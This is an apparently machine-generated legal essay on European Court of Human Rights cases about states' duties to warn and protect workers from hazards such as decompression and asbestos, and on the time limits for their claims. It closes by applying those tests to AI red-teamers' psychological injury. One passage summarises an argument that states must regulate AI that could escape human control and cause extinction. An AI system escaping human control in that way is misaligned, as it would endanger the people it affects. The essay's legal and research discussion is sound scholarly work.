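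Nordén also doubted that more openness would have prevented much illness. Norway's figures give this some support. Reported cases of decompression sickness fell from forty in 1979 to fifteen in 1980, long before the standard tables. There were eight or nine a year in 1988 and 1989, and four in total from 1991 to 2002. Because these figures are case counts rather than rates per dive, and companies had under-reported accidents, the figures cannot show how much difference the tables made.

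The majority could find a breach without settling this, because it was enough that better information "might conceivably" have helped to end the use of fast tables sooner. But the Court refused to compensate the men for lost earnings without better evidence that Norway's failing had caused those losses. It awarded each man 8,000 euros for distress. Norway later offered the same amount to other divers and survivors who had received redress under its 2004 compensation scheme, according to the Norwegian Government's *Redress for former divers and survivors*.

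In *ECtHR extends its case law on the right to information* (2014), the legal scholar Lieselot Verdonck argued that the Court had deepened the duty by requiring states, in some circumstances, to provide information as well as access to it. Verdonck noted that this could apply even to people who had not been refused access. A government could comply either by making companies disclose the information or by informing people itself.

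### What Malta said it had told the workers

Malta's position was weaker than Norway's. The divers in Norway's case knew that decompression could make them ill, whereas two former dockyard workers in Malta later recalled that they had not understood the danger of asbestos at all. Malta was also both employer and regulator. The European Court of Human Rights dealt with its arguments in two short paragraphs, 113 and 114.

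Malta said that *Guerra* was different because the Italian authorities had reports about the factory, whereas nobody had written any about asbestos at the yard. The Court treated the lack of reports as a further failing, and observed that Malta had apparently never collected information or carried out studies on asbestos at the applicants' workplace. It added that Malta had not claimed that the men could have obtained even general information about asbestos.

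Malta also said that its legislation contained enough warnings. But the 1987 regulations gave workers no right to information, and employers had no duty to inform them about the risks of asbestos until the rules of 2003 and 2006. The government cited guidance from the Occupational Health and Safety Authority as well, but that authority did not exist until after 2000, when the men's careers at the yard were ending.

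Malta then argued that anyone who worked in such a place would know the hazards. The Court found this hard to reconcile with the government's repeated claim that it had long been unaware of them itself, even though it ran the yard. Malta gave no date by which the workers had supposedly found out, and no evidence of how, so it did not establish that the two claims were about different periods, with everyone aware by the 1990s. Workers could also have known that the job was dusty without knowing that the dust can cause cancer thirty years later.

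The last argument was that handing out masks had implied a warning. The Court called this "inappropriate" without explaining why. A worker who is given a mask may infer that the dust is unpleasant to breathe, but he cannot learn from it what disease the dust can cause or whether the mask is good enough. According to the workers, the yard had also assured them that masks and ventilation would keep them safe. If so, they were more likely to take the masks as reassurance than as a warning.

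The judges concluded that Malta had neither provided adequate information nor made it accessible during the relevant part of the men's careers, even though they accepted elsewhere in the judgment that information about asbestos was public by the time Mr Attard died in 2006. Information available in a library or a court file is evidently not enough if nobody at a worker's workplace tells him about it.

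Since Malta had failed on both counts, the Court did not have to decide when a state must volunteer information and when it may wait for a request. It also did not say whether the lack of information alone would have been a violation. Its final conclusion referred only to Malta's failure "to legislate or take other practical measures". *Vilnes* is therefore the stronger precedent for a worker whose only complaint is that nobody warned him.

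### Whether a state must study the hazard

A state could easily avoid the duty to inform if it were allowed not to gather information. Three dissenting judges in *McGinley and Egan* gave an example of how this might happen. At a meeting in July 1958, two senior air force officers opposed blood tests for men at the nuclear tests. One remarked that if a man who was healthy before his posting later developed leukaemia, it might be difficult to refute a claim that radiation was responsible. The judges thought that information about the men's health should have existed, and that the authorities would have been grossly negligent if they had not gathered it.

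Sychenko reads *Brincat* as showing that studies or reports "could be a proper way" for a state to meet its duty to inform workers. This suggests, but does not establish, that a state may have to commission studies. The Court did mention the lack of studies as part of Malta's failure.

The older cases suggest the opposite. In *Guerra* the Court refused to read a general duty to collect information into Article 10. In *McGinley and Egan* the majority considered only the records that existed and did not criticise the government for failing to measure the two men's exposure. The residents in *Guerra* also asked for a study of their health. The Court said it had no power to order one, but that does not show that Italy had no duty to carry one out.

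*Vilnes* suggests a limit on what a state has to find out. According to a 1986 report for the Petroleum Directorate, an experiment to settle a single point about decompression could occupy a pressure-chamber complex for at least a year. The Court accepted that such research was expensive, complicated and slow. It faulted Norway for not sharing what it already knew, but not for lacking the answers.

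Foreign doctors had already published the essential findings, so Malta did not need new research to warn its workers. A study at the yard would have shown which jobs released the most dust and how much of it the men were breathing. It would have cost much less than discovering how asbestos causes cancer, and the 1987 regulations already provided for air tests. *Brincat* therefore supports a duty to make basic checks at a workplace where the state has reason to suspect a serious danger, but it does not establish a duty to pay for original science.

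*Cannavacciuolo*, the case about illegal waste dumping near Naples, is now better authority than *Brincat* for a duty to investigate. But the Court has not said how much money a state must spend on a hazard it only suspects.

### The form of the warning and commercial secrets

Sychenko points out that *Vilnes* did not specify how a state should inform people. *Brincat* rules out leaving workers to infer the danger from their equipment, but it doesn't settle whether a notice on a wall would be enough or each worker needs training. A website may be a sensible way to warn millions of residents, and in *Cannavacciuolo* the Court ordered Italy to set up a public information platform, according to illuminem's *European court finds Italy violated the right to life of Naples residents*. A yard with a known workforce could tell its workers directly.

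It is also unclear how certain a danger must be before the state has to tell workers about it. In *Vilnes*, specialists disagreed about the long-term effects of diving, and the Court treated this uncertainty as a reason for caution. Norway had to pass on its regulators' concerns as well as established facts. The regulators had been worried enough to write to a medical committee, and it is hard to see why the divers should not have been told too. However, a duty to announce every suspicion would be unworkable, and might lead workers to ignore the warnings that mattered.

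Warning people about a danger does not release a state from its duty to protect them from it. In *Locascia and Others v. Italy* (2023), the authorities had met their duty to inform residents of the risks of staying in a polluted area. The European Court of Human Rights still found that continuing pollution endangered the residents' health and that Italy had failed to strike a fair balance between the interests involved.

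The Court has said least about how much weight to give commercial secrecy. In *Guerra*, an Italian decree required mayors to inform the public but prohibited the officials who examined companies' reports from disclosing what they learned. The Court did not discuss the conflict. In *Vilnes* it criticised Norway for letting companies treat safety information as a business secret, but Norway had not shown that secrecy served any interest that outweighed the divers' health. A company might have a better case if its secret were more valuable or less closely connected with safety.

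One compromise would be to tell workers about the risk without publishing the secret. Norway could have told divers that a table was unusually fast compared with others without giving competitors the details. The Court mentioned this kind of comparison, but it also called for "full transparency" about the tables and did not say whether the comparison alone would have been enough. Confidential reports to a regulator would clearly not have been enough. The Petroleum Directorate had seen most of the tables by 1984, and Norway lost because the divers did not learn what the Directorate had found.

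## Getting redress when illness appears decades later

A former worker at Malta Drydocks could sue for damages in the ordinary civil courts, as Mary Pellicano had done, or bring constitutional redress proceedings. The eighteen workers and the Attard family chose constitutional proceedings. The Maltese courts told them they should have sued for damages first, and never decided whether Malta had protected them.

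### What each kind of claim paid for

A civil action of this kind is a claim in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful harm. In Malta, claimants could recover only financial loss (pecuniary damage), because the courts had for decades interpreted the Civil Code as excluding compensation for pain, fear or grief. A judge in constitutional proceedings could compensate both financial loss and suffering, with no upper limit, and could order other forms of redress. But the Maltese Constitution allows judges to decline such a case if the person has, or had, adequate means of redress under another law.

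The workers started their cases on 7 May 2009, when they were between 59 and 77, and the Attards started theirs on 19 April 2010. The judges declined to hear either group's case. In the Attards' case, the first judge reasoned that the family ultimately wanted money, which a civil court could have given them.

The Constitutional Court upheld all five decisions on 11 April 2011. It said that people could not let the time for a civil action run out and then turn to constitutional proceedings as a last resort. Relying on *Zavoloka v. Latvia* (2009), it also held that the Convention gave no right to compensation for suffering in such cases. It thought that, in any event, the workers had claimed only for financial loss, because their application asked for "pecuniary redress".

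Earlier Maltese rulings had been more generous to claimants. In 1994 the Constitutional Court said that judges need not reject a claim because the claimant had failed to use another remedy, if that remedy could repair only part of the harm. A year later it held that constitutional proceedings should prevail where a dispute included issues that no other court could resolve.

### Why Strasbourg did not require two lawsuits

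Malta repeated its objection in Strasbourg. Under the rule on exhaustion of domestic remedies, applicants must first use the effective remedies available in their own country, so that the state has a chance to put things right. If Malta had been right, the European Court of Human Rights would have rejected the complaints without considering whether the men had been safe at work.

The judges found that the Constitutional Court had read *Zavoloka* far too broadly. In that case, a negligent third party had killed the applicant's daughter in a traffic accident for which the Latvian authorities bore no responsibility, whereas the Maltese applicants blamed the state.

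Malta then argued that civil courts could sometimes compensate suffering. It cited two rulings from 2012, one on breach of contract and the other on unfair dismissal. The same judge had given both, and the government had appealed against one. The Strasbourg judges did not think that two rulings outweighed decades of practice to the contrary. Malta also described payments for lost opportunities as disguised awards for moral damage, but the judges classed them as financial compensation.

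Malta's better argument was that the applicants could have sued in tort for their financial losses and then brought constitutional proceedings for the rest. The Court agreed that combining the two procedures could have been effective. But it would have been slow, since the Pellicano case alone had taken ten years, and no settled rule of Maltese law required a civil action first. The applicants would have needed constitutional proceedings anyway to obtain everything they wanted, so the Court refused to blame them "for pursuing one remedy instead of two". It interpreted "pecuniary redress" as simply money.

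However, the Court found no legal error in the Maltese rulings and said that going to the ordinary courts first was desirable because it kept unnecessary cases away from the constitutional judges. So a worker in a country whose law clearly requires a civil action first could not safely rely on *Brincat* to skip it.

### Why the Article 13 claim failed

Article 13 of the Convention entitles people to an effective remedy before a national authority when a state has violated their rights. The applicants said the Constitutional Court had deprived them of one. Malta replied that they should have challenged the Constitutional Court's judgment in a new constitutional case. The European Court of Human Rights had already decided in other Maltese cases that applicants need not do this, partly because it takes too long.

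The Court nevertheless rejected the Article 13 complaint as manifestly ill-founded. It held that an effective remedy had existed, and that a remedy can be effective even if the claimant loses. Paragraph 138 cites paragraph 63 for this finding, but paragraph 63 explains why a civil action was not enough. The Court probably meant paragraph 66, where it accepted the combination of remedies.

The reasoning is unconvincing. A claimant who loses after a full hearing has had a remedy, but the Maltese judges had never examined whether the state failed these men. Article 13 also requires a remedy to work in practice, but the Court had said the constitutional procedure could provide compensation "in theory at least".

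The Court's answer would be stronger if the applicants could still have sued in tort after April 2011 and then returned to the constitutional judges, but the Court did not examine whether they could. The Constitutional Court's remark about expired time limits suggests that at least some of them may have been too late to sue, in which case they could no longer use the combined remedy.

### Why the missing investigation did not count against Malta

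Only the Attards could complain about the lack of an official inquiry. In *Öneryıldız* the Grand Chamber had held that when a dangerous activity kills people, the authorities must start an inquiry without waiting for a complaint. The inquiry must establish what happened, find any failings in the regulatory system and identify the officials involved. The Grand Chamber explained that public authorities are often the only ones who know enough to do this.

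The Attards argued that death certificates recording mesothelioma should have prompted the authorities to act. Malta answered that victims or their heirs had to sue and prove the link with asbestos. It added that the two deaths it knew of had occurred after the yard stopped operating. This was wrong about Paul Pellicano, who died in 1979.

The European Court of Human Rights held that Malta did not have to start an inquiry into Mr Attard's death on its own initiative. He had died because of conditions that lasted for decades and were not a mystery. A Maltese court had been able to hold the yard responsible for Pellicano's death without an official investigation, and information about asbestos was publicly available between that ruling in 1989 and Mr Attard's death in 2006. The Court found that the family should have complained to the authorities and asked for an inquiry. Because they had not,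 it rejected their complaint about the lack of one for failure to exhaust domestic remedies.

In the same judgment, the Court found that Malta had not adequately informed the workers and had apparently never studied asbestos at their workplace. This is consistent with its finding on an inquiry, because the men needed warnings while they worked at the yard, and the question of an inquiry arose only in 2006, when anyone could find out that asbestos causes mesothelioma.

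The inquiry that *Öneryıldız* requires must establish more than the cause of death. The Attards could not learn from public information about asbestos whether a health official had approved its use at the yard, whether anyone had considered testing the air, or who had decided that the masks were good enough. The Strasbourg judges set aside several of these questions because Malta did not answer them. If anyone still had the answers, it was probably the state, which is why the Grand Chamber required authorities to investigate on their own initiative.

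The Pellicano ruling did not fill this gap because it concerned only the yard's liability. Malta pointed out that the yard's managers had since retired or died, but that was, if anything, a reason to have investigated sooner.

The Court's position still has some merit. Mr Attard died decades after leaving the yard, and a doctor who signs a death certificate may not know where the patient worked in his twenties. Opening an inquiry into every death from an old industrial disease would take a great deal of work, while a family can write a letter of complaint with little effort. But relatives may not know that they have to write one.

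### A family that did ask for an inquiry

Unlike the Attards, the family in *Laterza et D'Errico c. Italie* (2025), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, had filed a criminal complaint. The dead man, identified as G.L., worked for the steelmaker Ilva in Taranto, in southern Italy, from 1980 to 2004, after four years at another metal company. He died of lung cancer in July 2010. His widow and son filed the complaint in February 2015, alleging manslaughter by persons unknown. They included an expert's report that he had worked among asbestos and other toxic substances for years.

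The prosecutor asked the local workplace-safety service to reconstruct G.L.'s career. The reconstruction took more than four years. The former Ilva company did not supply details of his work, and his earlier employer had closed. Ilva could find no evidence that it had distributed protective equipment. G.L. had also smoked. The service concluded that it could not establish with reasonable certainty that his work had caused the cancer, or identify who had broken any safety rules. Four days later the prosecutor asked to close the case.

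An Italian judge agreed in February 2022. She accepted that work might have caused the cancer, but several people had been responsible for safety over the years. She reasoned that a court could hold one of them criminally responsible only if it knew when G.L. had absorbed the dose that triggered the disease, and that no further evidence could establish this.

Italian courts had often faced this problem and used two theories. Under the "triggering dose" theory, only exposures that helped to start the disease count as its cause. The "correlated dose" theory, which was more common, also counts exposures during a later phase of the disease's development, because they speed it up. A manager who took over after the disease had begun might therefore still be responsible. Some courts had identified the relevant period and others had not been able to, but they decided after examining the scientific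 evidence.

The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that the investigation had been ineffective. The judge had cited no expert evidence and had not explained her choice of scientific approach. She had said she could not tell from the file when the disease began, yet she refused to collect more evidence on that point. Her reasoning was also circular, because she gave the number of managers both as the reason she had to identify when the disease began and as the reason she could not. The Court did not say that anyone was guilty or that a longer inquiry would have succeeded. It awarded no money because the family had not claimed any.

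*Laterza* leaves *Brincat* unchanged on who must act first. The Italian authorities already had a complaint, so the Court did not need to decide whether they should have acted without one. It did not hold the family's delay of more than four years after the death against them. The judgment makes a complaint much more worthwhile for relatives of someone who dies of an industrial disease, since authorities who have received one cannot close the case simply because the exposure lasted for decades under a series of managers.

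Italy had also argued that the family should have sued public authorities for damages over pollution. The Court rejected this for a reason similar to the one in *Brincat*. A person with several suitable remedies may choose one that addresses the main complaint, and this family wanted a criminal investigation.

### What the Maltese applicants received

In *Brincat* the European Court of Human Rights awarded the applicants a total of 187,000 euros for non-pecuniary damage, less than 9 per cent of the 2.16 million they had claimed. The awards ranged from 1,000 euros for Mr Dyer to 30,000 for the Attard family. Malta had suggested that the finding of a violation was enough, or that the applicants should receive no more than 1,000 euros each. The Court also awarded 30,000 euros for legal costs, less than half of what the applicants had claimed.

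The Court awarded nothing for financial loss. Most of the workers had claimed 40,000 euros each for lung damage, loss of independence and visits to specialists. The Court accepted that the violation had caused some of these losses, but the workers had not substantiated the amounts. Malta objected that the workers had used data from an insurance website.

Mr Attard's widow claimed 74,500 euros for four years' pay that she said her husband would have earned before retiring, and 20,000 euros for maintaining a home. The Court replied that he had died at 61, the retirement age in Malta, so there was no guarantee that he would have worked longer. It also saw no causal link between the violation and the cost of the home.

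In a civil case, Malta's Court of Appeal awarded another widow, Carmena Fenech, about 103,000 euros, more than three times what the Attard family later received in Strasbourg. Her husband had worked at the yard and died of mesothelioma. The court ruled on 3 December 2010, three days after the first constitutional judges had dismissed the eighteen workers' case.

This does not mean the Attards chose the wrong procedure. Carmena Fenech's damages covered expenses and her husband's lost future earnings, but to claim anything for suffering, she would have had to bring constitutional proceedings as well. Compensation based on earnings also works poorly for asbestos victims, because many fall ill near or after retirement, when they have little or no future earnings to lose.

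### Other asbestos awards in Malta

Maltese constitutional judges have also awarded compensation over the deaths of men who worked at the yard. Emanuel Caruana, who insulated pipes and drove vehicles there, fell ill in 2004 and died within a year, according to MaltaToday's *Asbestos victim heirs awarded €12,000 in compensation*. The judge found that the state had neither updated its laws nor warned the public, although doctors had recognised the danger by the late 1960s. The same judge decided a claim by Maria Rosaria Fenech, the widow of John Fenech, which was separate from Carmena Fenech's. He expressly agreed in that case with the Strasbourg court's view of Maltese legislation, MaltaToday reported.

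| Worker | Death | Type of claim | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmena Fenech's husband | Mesothelioma | Civil | About €103,000 |
| Mr Attard | 2006, aged 61 | Strasbourg | €30,000 |
| Andrew Psaila | 1988, aged 60 | Constitutional | €30,000 |
| Emanuel Caruana | 2005, aged 71 | Constitutional | €12,000 |
| John Fenech | Aged 78 | Constitutional | €9,000 |
| Salvatore Formosa | 1978 | Constitutional | None |

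In the four successful claims for suffering, the families of the men who died younger received more. That is too few cases to establish a rule, and the men did not all have the same disease. But the judge in John Fenech's case took into account how long Fenech had been retired before he fell ill. The judge also noted that Fenech had suffered in his last years and that his family had been at his side. He awarded 9,000 euros for the death, the same amount the Strasbourg court had given each of sixteen living men.

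The largest award went to the family of Paul Pullicino, who came from a different workplace, the government's Works Department. He developed mesothelioma after handling asbestos while servicing government vehicles. He sued in 2009, a year after his diagnosis, and a court later ordered the government to pay his heirs more than 200,000 euros, according to MaltaToday.

Salvatore Formosa's heirs received nothing because of the date of his death. The government argued that he had died before Malta adopted the Convention in 1987, and the judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction over events that predated the laws the family relied on, MaltaToday reported. Malta made the Convention part of its own law in 1987, but the treaty had bound the country internationally since 1967. Andrew Psaila also did most of his work at the yard before 1987, but he died in 1988 and his family won.

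Psaila's heirs also succeeded, although he had died more than twenty years before the ruling. Constitutional proceedings can therefore help families in Malta long after a death, unless the death happened too early for Maltese law to cover it.

### Moral damages in Malta since 2018

In *Brincat* the Strasbourg judges suggested that Malta might reduce the burden on its constitutional courts by letting ordinary civil courts compensate suffering. Malta has done this only in part. In 2018 Parliament amended the Civil Code to allow compensation for moral and psychological harm, but only when it results from particular criminal offences (Drago, *Appeals Court rules in favour of damages awarded by the Civil Court*).

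The amendment may have made other claims harder. Before 2018 the Code did not expressly exclude moral damages, and some judges had become more willing to recognise psychological harm. In *Azzopardi v. Sciberras* (2024), the Court of Appeal described the amendment as a "final blow" to moral damages in other tort cases. The court reasoned that Parliament had ruled them out for everything else by allowing them for certain crimes.

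A more recent ruling allows a little flexibility. On 11 November 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld an award of 10,000 euros to a woman injured in a car crash. The lower court had granted the sum on grounds of fairness, because money could not restore her earlier physical and mental condition. The defendants objected that these were in effect moral damages, but the Court of Appeal treated the award as payment for future medical expenses. Drago points out that the sum did not match any itemised cost and that the real expense would probably be higher.

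A worker with damaged lungs might use this ruling to claim for future treatment without listing every bill, but it would not help him claim for fear or distress. He still has to bring constitutional proceedings for those, much as the eighteen workers did in 2009, unless his case involves one of the listed crimes.

### How Malta carried out the judgment

The judgment became final on 24 October 2014. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states, then had to supervise how Malta carried it out. In its action report of July 2015, Malta said that the case had been properly dealt with and that no further measures for the applicants seemed necessary. The report contained nothing about medical check-ups for the men, although the Court had described them as at risk of cancer.

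Malta answered the criticism of the masks by saying the company was in liquidation, and the criticism about information by citing guidance from its workplace-safety authority. It had also sent the judgment to government departments. Its report contained no proposal to find or compensate other former workers.

Malta had little legal pressure to do more. The Court had not ordered a compensation scheme, and it had rejected the complaints about Article 13 and the lack of an inquiry, so Malta could comply with the judgment without reforming its remedies or investigating the yard's history. The Caruana family's case took several years. The state contested the Fenech family's claim by arguing that the government had not known asbestos was dangerous, although the Court had already rejected a similar defence.

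### Time limits that expire before diagnosis

In many countries a claim can expire while the victim still feels well. States set time limits so that people and companies cannot be sued indefinitely over old events. A relative limitation period starts when the victim learns of the harm and who caused it. An absolute period starts at a fixed point, regardless of what the victim knows. If that point is the last exposure to asbestos, the victim can sue only if the illness appears before the period ends.

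Four months before *Brincat*, the Strasbourg court examined Switzerland's absolute ten-year limit for bringing a claim. Hans Moor had breathed in asbestos at an engineering factory until 1978, and doctors diagnosed his cancer in 2004. He would have had to sue by 1988, sixteen years before the diagnosis, according to Swissinfo's *Asbestos victims achieve victory at European court*. He claimed damages from his former employer shortly before he died in 2005, aged 58, but the Swiss courts dismissed the claim as too late.

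The Strasbourg court held by six votes to one that Switzerland had denied the Moor family access to a court, which Article 6 of the Convention guarantees. Where science establishes that a person could not have known they had a disease, courts should take this into account when calculating the time limit. The Swiss courts let the family pursue the claim in 2015, according to the Council of Europe's *Howald Moor and Others v. Switzerland*.

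Switzerland also changed its law but did not solve the problem. The government proposed an absolute limit of thirty years for claims over deaths and injuries, but Parliament chose twenty, still counted from the harmful act. The new limit took effect in 2020 and did not revive claims that had already expired. The Committee of Ministers had ended its supervision of the case on 25 September 2019. Six weeks later, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court confirmed that it had not changed its approach to when the limit begins.

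That ruling led to *Jann-Zwicker et Jann c. Suisse* (2024), a European Court of Human Rights judgment. Marcel Jann had never worked with asbestos, but as a child he lived beside a factory where Eternit made asbestos cement, in a house his parents rented from the company. He said dust came in through his bedroom windows, he played on the factory's pipes, and he watched workers unload bags of asbestos at the railway station. He moved away in 1972, aged 19. Doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma in 2004, and he died two years later.

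In 2009, his widow and son sued the company's alleged successor, two sons of its former owner and the Swiss railways. They asked for 110,000 Swiss francs for his suffering. The Swiss courts held that the claim had expired in 1982, 22 years before anyone knew he was ill.

Switzerland defended the result partly by pointing to the long delay. The family had sued 37 years after he moved away, so even the thirty-year limit the government first proposed would have barred their claim. The argument has some force, because witnesses die and companies change hands. One defendant was sued as the successor of a business that had been restructured several times.

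The European Court of Human Rights accepted that legal certainty is a legitimate aim but unanimously found a breach of Article 6. Mesothelioma can take 45 years or more to appear, so the judges reasoned that a ten-year limit starting with the last exposure will always defeat an asbestos claim, and a twenty-year limit will very often do so. They focused on whether the starting point and any pauses in the period left victims a real chance to sue, and did not set a maximum or minimum period.

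Mr Attard died 32 years after he left Malta Drydocks, so even a thirty-year limit running from his last exposure would have expired before his death. Austria has a thirty-year limit that runs from the harmful act. Its Supreme Court had considered this long enough to distinguish it from the Swiss limit, but Spitzer and Perner (2024) argue that the Jann judgment requires Austria to reconsider.

Long service can help a worker under the Swiss approach. On the day it dismissed the Jann family's claim, the Federal Supreme Court partly allowed an appeal by the heirs of a man who had worked with asbestos until 1998. It held that if his employer had never protected him, the time limit began only when his exposure ended. This does not help someone who, like Mr Attard, changed jobs decades before falling ill.

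### Compensation funds and delays in court

A compensation fund can avoid some of these disputes. Switzerland created one for asbestos victims in 2017, and by November 2021 it had supported more than 100 people with mesothelioma and allocated over 10 million francs. Switzerland argued that the Jann family should have applied. But the fund at first covered only people whose symptoms appeared after 2006, which excluded the family. Applicants also had to give up any lawsuit and could not appeal to a court if the fund refused them. The European Court of Human Rights welcomed the fund but held that the family did not have to use it.

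The Strasbourg court also found that the case had taken too long. The Federal Supreme Court had suspended it for more than four and a half years to wait for Parliament to change the time limits, although the family asked for the case to continue. The Strasbourg court awarded the widow and son 20,800 francs, according to The Swiss Times' *Asbestos victims* (2024).

The family then asked the Federal Supreme Court to reopen its decision, and the court did so on 19 February 2025 (Swiss Federal Supreme Court, *4F_7/2025*, 2025). It refused to award the 110,000 francs itself because no Swiss court had yet examined the claim. It sent the case back to the high court in Glarus, which has to consider the relative time limit, according to Swissinfo's *Top Swiss court approves appeal against asbestos ruling*.

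The old relative limit was one year, and the family had sued nearly five years after the diagnosis. They argued that the year did not begin until August 2008, when the Swiss courts finally rejected Marcel Jann's criminal complaint, which would mean they sued with less than a month left. More than twenty years after the diagnosis, they still did not know whether a court would decide if anyone was responsible for his death.

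France also lets people claim for anxiety over asbestos before they fall ill. In *SAS Iveco France v. France* (2022), the Strasbourg court accepted French rules that presume in the victim's favour unless the employer shows grounds for avoiding liability. Such a claim would suit someone like Mr Dyer, and would let workers sue while colleagues and managers can still give evidence. However, a judge would have to decide how much to award for the fear of a cancer that may never appear.

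## Whether harms to people who work on AI would meet the judgment's tests

People who work on AI may face two kinds of harm. Some spend hours a week reading, writing or looking at disturbing material and may become ill from it, which would be an injury at work. Others are healthy but fear that the systems their company builds could one day kill a great many people, themselves included. Employees share that danger with everyone else and would still face it if they resigned.

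### What lawyers have written about *Brincat* and AI

No published work seems to apply *Brincat* to employees of AI developers. A December 2025 article on Verfassungsblog noted that none of the Court's key judgments on technology had concerned AI as such. Any answer about these employees is therefore a prediction from cases about other hazards.

The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written mainly for government officials, is the nearest thing to an official view. It cites *Brincat* for the point that a state's margin of appreciation shrinks as the threat becomes more serious, and concludes that states could have much less freedom in how they regulate AI businesses whose systems pose serious risks. It also mentions *Vilnes*, the divers' case, as an example of the duty to inform workers of risks to their health.

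This reads a lot into *Brincat*. In paragraph 116 the Court rejected the defence of a state that had done almost nothing about a proven carcinogen. That is a weak basis for a rule about a technology whose dangers are disputed. The handbook also deals mostly with how public authorities use AI. Its chapter on employment has sections on privacy, discrimination and freedom of association, but none on the health of people who build or test AI systems.

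Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely partly on *Budayeva*, the mudslide case, whose principles the Court repeated in *Brincat*. They reason that if a state must protect people from a mudslide, the threat need not come from a human being, so the duty would also cover an AI system that had escaped human control. Their argument concerns the whole population, not employees in particular. Sancin, a law professor in Ljubljana, has introduced a set of articles on AI and the right to life from a research project on what that right requires of states.

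### Evidence of psychological injury

Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can correct the fault. Content moderators review what people post online, and data labellers sort the text and images that companies use to train AI systems. All three jobs can expose workers to violent material, hate speech and depictions of child abuse. Researchers know most about the effects on moderators. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that there was still little empirical research on how red-teaming affects the people who do it.

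Some of the best figures come from *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025), which surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at a company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. On a standard questionnaire, 24.4 per cent had moderate to severe psychological distress, and about a third had scores that suggested clinical depression. An earlier anonymous online survey found moderate to severe distress in 34.6 per cent. The newer survey is less likely to have attracted mainly people harmed by the work, because four in five moderators answered it. But they had been in the job for 21 months on average, compared with 52 in the earlier research, so the lower figure may partly reflect shorter exposure.

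Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored 4.68 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than once a month. This resembles the link between dust and scarred lungs that Merewether and Price found in 1930, but it is weaker evidence. The moderators decided what counted as distressing, so someone who was already unwell might have reported seeing more of it. The study had no comparison group outside moderation, and it missed people who had left the job. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

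*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 67 people and interviews with 22, carried out between June and August 2023. Of those surveyed, 51 moderated content, 36 labelled data and only 9 worked as red-teamers, with many doing more than one of these jobs. On average they rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours a week with such material tended to sleep worse. Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on it, while most people surveyed spent 30 to 40.

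The interviews suggest that red-teaming can cause a kind of distress that moderation usually does not. One participant had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers talked, and then use that language at work. The researchers found that people who were better at making a model misbehave could feel worse about having done it.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on the fact that red-teamers play the part of someone who wants harmful material, as well as seeing it. The paper has no sample of its own and draws its evidence from other occupations. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence they had seen. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed signs of stress when they gave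 electric shocks to a woman they knew was not real. The effect was weaker when they communicated with her only by text.

These comparisons make harm plausible but don't show how common it is. The veterans had killed real people, and the experiment measured stress at the time, not lasting illness. Pendse and colleagues also report that red-teamers in a study by the AI developer Anthropic felt positive about the task, though they were crowdworkers recruited online, not employees.

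It is often unclear who employs the people in these studies. Spence and DeMarco's moderators worked for a specialist moderation company, not an AI developer. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 52 people were full-time employees and 14 were full-time contractors, but the researchers did not record who employed them, to protect their anonymity. The researchers recruited partly through companies that supply such workers, so some of the full-time employees may well have worked for a supplier. None of this research shows how often a developer's own red-teamers become ill.

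### A red-teamer with post-traumatic stress disorder

Suppose a man has spent three years as a red-teamer in the London office of a private AI developer, getting its models to describe torture and write terrorist propaganda. A psychiatrist diagnoses him with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). He complains that the United Kingdom, a party to the Convention, failed to protect him.

A red-teamer could probably prove his exposure more precisely than the dockyard workers could. Nobody seems to have measured the dust at the yard, but red-teamers document the harmful output they obtain, and the company may still have the conversations on its computers. He might need a court order to get these records, because developers sometimes require red-teamers to keep their findings confidential.

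Causation would be harder to prove. The European Court of Human Rights could largely infer the cause of Mr Attard's cancer from the diagnosis and his work at the yard. But PTSD can also result from a car crash, an assault or military service, and the government would look for such a cause in the worker's history. The existing surveys could not settle the matter because they do not compare red-teamers with similar people in other jobs, so nobody can calculate from them what share of cases the work causes.

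But PTSD is easier to trace to a cause than depression or anxiety. Doctors diagnose it only after a traumatic experience, and the content of the flashbacks may show which one. If the man keeps seeing scenes that he got a model to produce, that would be good evidence that his work was at least part of the cause.

A government expert might reply that the scenes were invented. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual accepts work-related exposure through a screen as a possible cause of PTSD. But it refers to details of traumatic events, such as those police officers learn in child-abuse cases, so it is debatable whether machine-written fiction counts. A red-teamer who had also studied real extremist material would have a stronger case.

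Doctors and courts have accepted that viewing content on a screen for work can cause serious mental illness. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, described a moderator with PTSD at a Barcelona hospital. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental illness was due to work. They also mention that Meta settled a lawsuit over moderators' psychological injuries, though a settlement does not establish what caused the injuries.

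The right to life would probably not cover him, because PTSD is not usually life-threatening in itself. It might if he had tried to kill himself. In *Jeanty v. Belgium* (2020), the Court applied Article 2 to a detainee who had attempted suicide several times without serious injury, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). But the state controls almost every part of a detainee's life, which is not true of an office worker's.

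Article 8 fits better because private life includes a person's psychological integrity. The government could cite *Tănase*, the road accident case, and argue that the red-teamer chose his job. His best answer is *Vilnes*, where the divers had also chosen their jobs and still won under Article 8.

The dates of his employment would affect what the state ought to have known. Hardly anyone had studied red-teamers before 2023, so a man who did this work from 2020 to 2022 would have to rely on research about moderators, police officers and others who deal with traumatic material. A man who started in 2025 could also cite Zhang and colleagues and OpenAI's account of its work with outside red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues report that OpenAI recommended mental health resources and informed consent because of the potential for psychological harm.

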